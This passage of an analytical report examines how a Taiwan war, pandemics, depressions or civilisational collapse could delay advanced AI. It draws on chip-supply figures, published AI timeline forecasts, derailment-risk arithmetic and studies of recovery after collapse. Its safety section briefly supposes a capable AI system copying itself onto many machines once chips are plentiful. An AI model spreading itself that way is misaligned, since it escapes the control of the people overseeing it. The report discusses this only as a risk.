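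A small supply from outside Taiwan could replace the chips that fail. If the world's stock of AI computing power is growing 2.5-fold a year, factories making a tenth as much as they do now would add about 9 per cent to the stock in a year, which would replace the failures but allow almost no growth.

Leading AI companies could also rent or buy compute that others use now, since Epoch AI finds that most AI compute is probably outside the top companies. Training compute for frontier models doubles about every five months, so a company that doubled its compute this way would make up for about five months of missing growth. A company could instead move its own chips from other uses to training. Epoch AI estimates that such shifts alone could keep training compute growing fivefold a year for one or two years after growth in the company's total compute slows. But this would leave fewer chips for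 experiments, and taking chips from paying customers would reduce the revenue that funds the work.

In an emergency, the American government could force cloud companies to give their chips to one AI developer. That developer might then slow down very little, or even speed up, while its rivals fell behind. A war over Taiwan could therefore do more to concentrate frontier AI in one government-backed project than to slow the most advanced system.

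The United States would probably start with a large advantage over China. American companies own most of the largest data centres, and the country would still have Intel and TSMC's Arizona factories. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* says that China also gets much of its compute from Taiwanese factories, directly or through smugglers, and that Washington would almost certainly cut off what it could. China's own chip factories are less advanced, but a war might leave them running. The longer the world went without Taiwan's chips, the more the balance between the two countries would depend on whose factories expanded faster.

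### Whether AI progress makes an attack more likely

Taiwan's chip industry was long thought to protect it from attack by China, because an attack would deprive China of chips too. Taiwanese often call this the "silicon shield". Powers-Riggs and Bresnick argue that American export controls have weakened it. China now has limited access to the best chips, so it has less to lose if production stops, while its main rival, the United States, depends on them. They also argue that China has limited time to exploit this dependence, because an attack would do less harm to American AI once factories in Arizona can make and package enough chips. But they think the United States is unlikely to become meaningfully independent of Taiwan before 2030.

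Stratechery argues that if the United States alone had AI that gave it an unassailable military advantage, China's best strategy would be to destroy TSMC. China could do this with missiles, without invading Taiwan. Stratechery therefore recommends selling Nvidia's chips to China and letting Chinese companies buy from TSMC, so that losing TSMC would hurt China too. The drawback is that China's AI would improve faster. Anthropic's Dario Amodei has compared chip sales to China to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea.

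The delay estimates weaken the case for an attack. China would risk war with the United States to slow American AI by perhaps one to five years, and it would lose some of its own chips. An attack just before a breakthrough would achieve least, because the chips needed for the breakthrough would already be in American data centres. An earlier attack would do more damage, but Chinese leaders would then have less reason to believe that a breakthrough was coming. They might, however, expect a longer delay than estimated, or fear American AI enough to think that even one year was worth the risk.

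Powers-Riggs and Bresnick expect politics to matter most. The Communist Party has staked its legitimacy on taking Taiwan, while a weak economy and doubts about the army's readiness are reasons to wait. Chinese leaders may also think that predictions of human-level AI are exaggerated. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* argues that a war could begin for reasons unrelated to AI, before either government takes advanced AI seriously. In that case, forecasters could learn little from the state of American AI about when Taiwan's chip supply might stop.

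## How likely a breakdown is to stop AI, and whether AI could restart

A war over Taiwan could delay AI by perhaps one to five years, but most published forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive leave out the chance of such a war or of most other political disasters. The most widely quoted forecasts come from AI Impacts, a research group that surveys people who publish at leading AI conferences. Its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) drew 2,778 responses. The group asked when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and told respondents to assume that science "continues without major negative disruption". The combined answers gave a 50 per cent chance by 2047, and *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), the paper on the survey, also reports a 10 per cent chance by 2027. The group's *2022 Expert Survey on Progress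 in AI* (2022) was based on the same assumption about science.

The condition makes sense in a survey of AI researchers, who know no more than other educated people about wars or pandemics. But others often omit it when they repeat the date. For example, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) leave it out of the summary of their review for the think tank RAND, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*.

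The AI Futures Project settled how its forecasts should treat disruption only in August 2026. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) admit that their documentation had implied that their forecasts allowed for non-technical slowdowns, such as government intervention, but that they had hardly thought about this and some of them were assuming the opposite. They now forecast when AI would reach each milestone if it developed as fast as is technically feasible.

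*Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* accepts that a forecasting model can leave out wars, but argues that forecasters should say so clearly and estimate how likely the omitted events are. It mentions one scenario that includes a Chinese blockade of Taiwan, but not until 2034 and only in response to American cyberattacks on Chinese AI.

### A future without surprises

AI 2027, a scenario published by the AI Futures Project in 2025, describes AI taking over AI research and reaching superintelligence within about three years. Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, called it "unrealistically smooth". He expected shocks such as tariffs on chips, a terrorist attack or a superpower's war with its neighbour. Some surprises could speed AI up, but he thought the worst could slow it down by much more.

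Harms did not think the forecasters had overlooked this. They had chosen the most plausible next step at every point, which leaves out unlikely events even when at least one of them is likely to happen. Suppose 20 unrelated shocks each have a 5 per cent chance of occurring. The most likely story contains none of them, but the chance that none occurs is only 36 per cent (0.95^20). Harms thought this was why the most likely story ended in 2027 while the median date was around 2030 or 2031.

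He also thought China might well blockade Taiwan by August 2027, and at first expected the disruption to slow AI within a month. He later accepted a correction from another researcher, Ryan Greenblatt, that the effect would take longer.

AI 2027 also describes war games based on its scenario, in which players act out what follows April 2027. Every game includes cyberattacks, Taiwan is sometimes invaded, and a few games escalate into a third world war. Most still end with superintelligence. These results are weak evidence that AI would survive a war, because the games begin when AI is already close to automating research and companies already have most of the chips they need.

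*Relevant pre-AGI possibilities* (Kokotajlo, 2020) lists events that might happen before advanced AI, including a global catastrophe. It includes a button that generates random futures from probabilities the reader enters. Kokotajlo warned that the button ignores connections between events, such as a war making a depression more likely.

### Five ways to miss 2043

The most detailed attempt to estimate the risk of derailment is *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023). They defined transformative artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can do nearly all valuable work, including physical work, at human cost or less, and that companies have deployed on a large scale. They listed ten conditions for reaching this by 2043, estimated the probability of each assuming the earlier ones held, and multiplied the probabilities. Five of the ten conditions were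 about avoiding derailment.

| Cause of derailment | Chance of avoiding it by 2043 | Chance of avoiding it by 2100 | Reasoning for 2043 |
|---|---|---|---|
| War | 70% | 90% | 40% chance of severe war, and about 75% that it delays AI past the deadline |
| Pandemic | 90% | 95% | 5% risk from natural pandemics and 5% from engineered ones |
| Depression | 95% | 98% | 10% chance of a depression, and 50% that it delays AI past the deadline |
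| Regulation | 70% | 90% | Governments react to fears about jobs and security |
| AI-caused delay | 90% | 95% | Early AGI may itself advise people to slow down |
| All five | 38% | 72% | Product of the rows above |

The chances that war, pandemic and depression do not delay transformative AGI past 2043 are 0.70, 0.90 and 0.95 respectively. Multiplying these gives about 0.60, or a 40 per cent chance that at least one of them does. Including regulation and AI-caused delay raises this to 62 per cent.

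Allyn-Feuer and Sanders relied on other forecasters for the risk of war. In 2021, six superforecasters gave a median 14 per cent chance of a conflict between China and Taiwan with at least 100 deaths within five years. If the yearly risk stays the same, that becomes 36 per cent over 15 years. The five years ended in July 2026 without such a conflict, as the superforecasters had thought most likely. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders also gave a nuclear war between great powers a 10 per cent chance. They then raised their estimate of the overall risk, because a government that saw a rival approaching transformative AGI might attack while it still could.

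Only part of the 62 per cent is a risk from political failure, because regulation needs a government that can enforce it, and a strong state is as able to start a war as a weak one. The list has no separate entry for energy shortages, climate change or the failure of a state.

The forecast would also have been almost as pessimistic if it had assumed no derailments. The probabilities of the other five conditions, including cheap robots and enough chips and power, multiply to about 1.1 per cent, and the risk of derailment lowers this to 0.4 per cent.

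### Whether the risks overlap

Multiplying the figures is correct only if each was estimated assuming that the other disasters had not happened. Critics suspected that the paper counted some risks twice, because one disaster can lead to another. Troop movements in the First World War helped spread the 1918 influenza, and the Great Depression helped bring the Nazis to power. The two authors replied that the worst wars, pandemics and recessions of the past century seemed fairly independent to them, and that they had tried to estimate each risk assuming the others did not occur.

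The dispute changes the combined risk from war, pandemic and depression only moderately. If pandemics and depressions derailed AI only when a war also did, that risk would be 30 per cent instead of 40. With all five causes, the range is wider, from 30 to 62 per cent.

Another critic objected that the method is lopsided. It has a separate entry for the harm war does to AI development, but any help from war must be counted under other conditions, such as chip production, where a forecaster can easily forget it. The critic guessed that an invasion of Taiwan had perhaps a 20 per cent chance of making transformative AGI by 2043 more likely, and a higher chance if the war began by about 2030. That is plausible, since American spending in the Second World War sped up the technologies the armed forces wanted. The authors called such disagreements reasonable and their own figures rough guesses. They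 also stressed that they were estimating the chance that a war would delay transformative AGI past 2043, not the chance of a war, since most wars would cause no such delay.

### How the forecast looks in December 2026

The overall figure of 0.4 per cent now looks much too low. A group of forecasters gave a median date of 2030 for AI that is better than humans at every cognitive task, according to AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, on software engineering (SWE), puts the chance that AI fully automates AI research by the end of 2028 at slightly below 30 per cent, almost double the author's previous estimate.

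These milestones don't require robots, so they are easier to reach than transformative AGI. But later evidence has weakened two of Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's reasons for pessimism. They expected hardware to become at most about 100 times as cost-efficient within 15 years, and gave AI only a 16 per cent chance of doing human-level work for less than $25 an hour. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls 13-fold a year, which would make it 100 times lower in under two years. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders also doubted that early, expensive AI would speed up research much. In an April 2026 survey, Anthropic's staff estimated on average that AI made their coding four times as fast, according to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. Kokotajlo's own estimate for AI companies is only twice as fast. Cheap robots that can do most physical work may still take much longer.

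The estimates of war and pandemic risk rest on separate evidence, so they can be right even if the headline figure is wrong. But they depend on when AI arrives. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders assumed that transformative AGI, if it came by 2043, would probably come in the last five years of that period, when even a short delay would push it past 2043. They advise anyone who expects it within 5 or 10 years to lower the estimates of derailment risk substantially.

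### Why shorter timelines shrink the risk

If AI arrives sooner, there is less time for a disaster to happen first. With a constant yearly risk of derailment r, the risk over n years is

risk = 1 − (1 − r)^n

| Yearly risk | Over 5 years | Over 10 years | Over 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 2% | 5% | 10% |
| 1% | 5% | 10% | 18% |
| 2.5% | 12% | 22% | 40% |
| 5% | 23% | 40% | 64% |

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders put the risk from war, pandemic and depression at 40 per cent over 20 years, or about 2.5 per cent a year. If transformative AGI is five years away, the same yearly risk adds up to only 12 per cent. Even that may be too high, because a disaster in the last year or so might come too late to cause much delay.

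The same arithmetic can correct the 2023 survey's forecast for the risk of derailment. A yearly risk of 1 per cent adds up to 21 per cent over the 24 years to 2047. If a derailment before AI arrived always delayed it past 2047, the survey's 50 per cent chance of AI by that year would fall to between 39 and 50 per cent, depending on how often AI would arrive before a derailment. This would change the forecast less than the survey's own revision between 2022 and 2023, when its date moved by 13 years.

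The yearly risk may not be constant, however. If AI progress makes war more likely, as Allyn-Feuer and Sanders believe, the most dangerous years are those just before a breakthrough, and faster progress makes them come sooner without avoiding them. A yearly risk of 3 per cent over five years adds up to about 14 per cent, not far below the 18 per cent from a yearly risk of 1 per cent over 20 years.

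For Taiwan, some estimates are much higher than 1 per cent a year. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* reports that users of Manifold, a prediction market that uses play money, gave an invasion a 22 per cent chance by the end of 2027 and 37 per cent before 2030. The post's author thought the first figure slightly too high and had bet against it. If three-quarters of such invasions derailed AI, as Allyn-Feuer and Sanders assume for severe wars, the second figure would imply a 28 per cent chance of derailment before 2030. But AI development would have less time to recover from an invasion by the early 2030s than by 2043, so a war that delayed AI past the early 2030s might not delay it past 2043.

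### If industrial society collapsed everywhere

A war or depression would probably delay AI by years or decades. AI development would end for good only if a disaster destroyed industrial society nearly everywhere and the survivors could not rebuild it. Such a collapse would be far larger than any on record.

Luisa Rodriguez examined this possibility in a draft from 2019 and 2020, assuming that survivors eventually lost both industry and farming. Farming arose separately in several regions after the last ice age, so she expects people would take it up again wherever the climate allowed. Whether industry would return is harder to judge, because it began only once, in eighteenth-century Britain. It may need a rare combination of conditions, or it may have spread so fast that no other society had time to develop it independently. *Civilization Re-Emerging After a Catastrophic Collapse* raises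 the second possibility but calls it very speculative. China under the Song dynasty had blast furnaces and water-powered textile machines many centuries before Britain industrialized, but its growth stalled in the thirteenth century.

Rodriguez guesses that a society starting from early farming would take around 10,000 years to industrialise. But survivors would have books, tools and machines to copy, so she estimates that they would recover today's level of technology in 100 to 3,700 years, or in 1,000 to 33,000 on more pessimistic assumptions. She puts the chance of recovery at 97 to 99.99 per cent.

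These percentages are high because they allow only for natural threats to human survival, at a yearly risk of 1 in 870,000. A recovery that took 3,700 years would carry a risk of extinction of about 0.4 per cent (3,700 / 870,000). The calculation leaves out the possibility that people survive but never rebuild industry. When Rodriguez published the draft, she warned that parts of it were probably wrong and that she now considered permanent stagnation somewhat more likely. Her main reason was extreme climate change, which could last for hundreds of thousands of years and make farming harder than it was for the first farmers.

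In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), the philosopher William MacAskill estimates the chance of recovery from a catastrophe that kills 99 per cent of people, leaving about 80 million. He puts it at roughly 95 per cent if the survivors have coal that is easy to reach, and 90 per cent if they don't. In a comment on *What If 99% of Humanity Vanished?*, a video based on MacAskill's book, Haydn Belfield, who studies catastrophic risks, also calls a collapse without recovery unlikely.

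Coal matters because early industry needs a cheap source of intense heat to make iron, cement and glass, and a society at that stage would find solar panels too difficult to make. People have already dug up much of the coal near the surface, and extracting the rest often requires modern machinery. Lewis Dartnell, who wrote a book on rebuilding civilisation and supervised Rodriguez's research, thinks an industrial revolution without coal would be very difficult at the least. Charcoal from wood could replace some of it, but forests grow slowly. Survivors would have an advantage with metals, because ruined cities would contain large amounts of refined steel and copper.

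*Fruit picking as an existential risk* argues that if each civilisation uses up the resources that are easiest to reach, each recovery will be harder than the last. A second collapse would then be more dangerous than the first, even if the first recovery succeeded.

### What would survive of AI

Papers on AI would probably last longest. Printed books can survive for centuries, and the basic ideas behind today's language models fit into a few of them. A hard drive may last only a few years in use, and magnetic tape a few decades in good storage, so someone would have to keep copying digital files. Trained models exist only in digital form, so even the widely copied open-weight ones would need repeated copying to survive.

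Some models are small enough to run on a laptop, which a single solar panel can power. In the first years after a collapse, people who had lost access to experts could use such a model to learn how to make fertiliser or repair a generator. No earlier society had this advantage, and Rodriguez could hardly have taken it into account in 2020. It would last only as long as the hardware. At the roughly 9 per cent yearly fault rate of Meta's processors in 2024, about 15 per cent of chips would still work after 20 years and 1 per cent after 50. Chips in storage would probably last longer than chips under constant load, but the models would still be usable only for decades unless people learned to make new chips.

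Chipmaking would be the hardest part of AI development to restore, because it relies on skills that aren't written down and on suppliers in many countries. Even if every machine in Taiwan's chip factories survived, a world of 80 million people would have too few specialists to keep the machines running and too few customers to cover the cost.

Survivors would probably begin with much simpler chips, like those of the 1960s and 1970s, and work up from there. They could progress faster than the first time because they would know which approaches had worked. Much depends on whether they began while experienced engineers were still alive. Rodriguez expects the loss of technology to become much harder to reverse once the people who ran the old systems have died.

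A catastrophe that spared a few industrial countries would be far less damaging. Their engineers could keep making older chips and run existing models on the hardware they had. AI development might restart within decades, though probably not with the most advanced chips, which no country can make alone today.

### Whether a breakdown would make AI safer

Some people who fear advanced AI might welcome any delay, whatever its cause. Researchers are still unsure how to control very capable AI systems, and more time could help them find out. Harms thinks humanity will probably be safe if it reaches 2050 without handing control to AI or causing some other huge disaster. He argues that researchers can already do useful safety work on existing models, so developers don't have to build more capable systems to learn what the dangers are.

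AI researchers as a whole are divided about how fast AI should progress. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, 35 per cent said that slower progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, 38 per cent chose faster progress and 27 per cent chose the current speed. Respondents had to assume that any change in speed would affect all projects equally, which a war would not do.

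The AI Futures Project wants a planned slowdown. In its *AI 2040: Plan A*, the United States, China and other powers agree to develop superintelligence slowly and verify that everyone complies. Thomas Larsen, one of the authors, told Axios' *First look* (2026) that this could spread the change over "maybe a decade or so" instead of a single year. Governments would then have more time to deal with job losses and concentrated power. The plan needs states that can inspect data centres and trust each other's inspectors, so a political breakdown could delay AI but leave governments unable to use the extra time well.

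A breakdown could also slow safety research more than it slows AI. Suppose a disruption lasts n years, delays AI by d years and cuts safety research to a fraction s of its usual pace while it lasts. By the time AI arrives, the change in completed safety work, measured in years at the usual pace, is

change = d − n × (1 − s)

If two years without new chips delay AI by 1.1 years, more safety research will be done before AI arrives only if researchers keep working at more than 45 per cent of their normal pace during those two years. They might well manage this in a blockade, because their offices would stay open and their models would still run. In a world war, governments might move both the researchers and their chips to military projects. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* predicts that a war in which leaders saw AI as decisive would bring secret crash programmes and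 attacks on data centres, and leave little room for safety research or cooperation.

Recovery from a long chip shortage could also be dangerous. Kokotajlo describes a "hardware underhang", in which researchers know how to build advanced AI but lack the chips to run it. An underhang offers some protection while it lasts, because a new system could not copy itself onto many machines or improve quickly. But if algorithms had kept improving during the shortage, AI could advance very fast when chip production recovered, leaving people less time to react than if chips and algorithms had improved together.

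The argument for a second chance is stronger after a worldwide collapse, because the survivors could build new institutions and learn from old mistakes. Kokotajlo also thinks a global catastrophe might draw more attention to projects that help deal with such problems. But the survivors would have to go through the dangerous stage of AI development again, and they might know less about safety than researchers do now if the relevant work had existed only on company servers. They would also know from the start that advanced AI was possible and how much power it could give, so rival states in a poor and distrustful world might race to build it as soon as they could make the chips.
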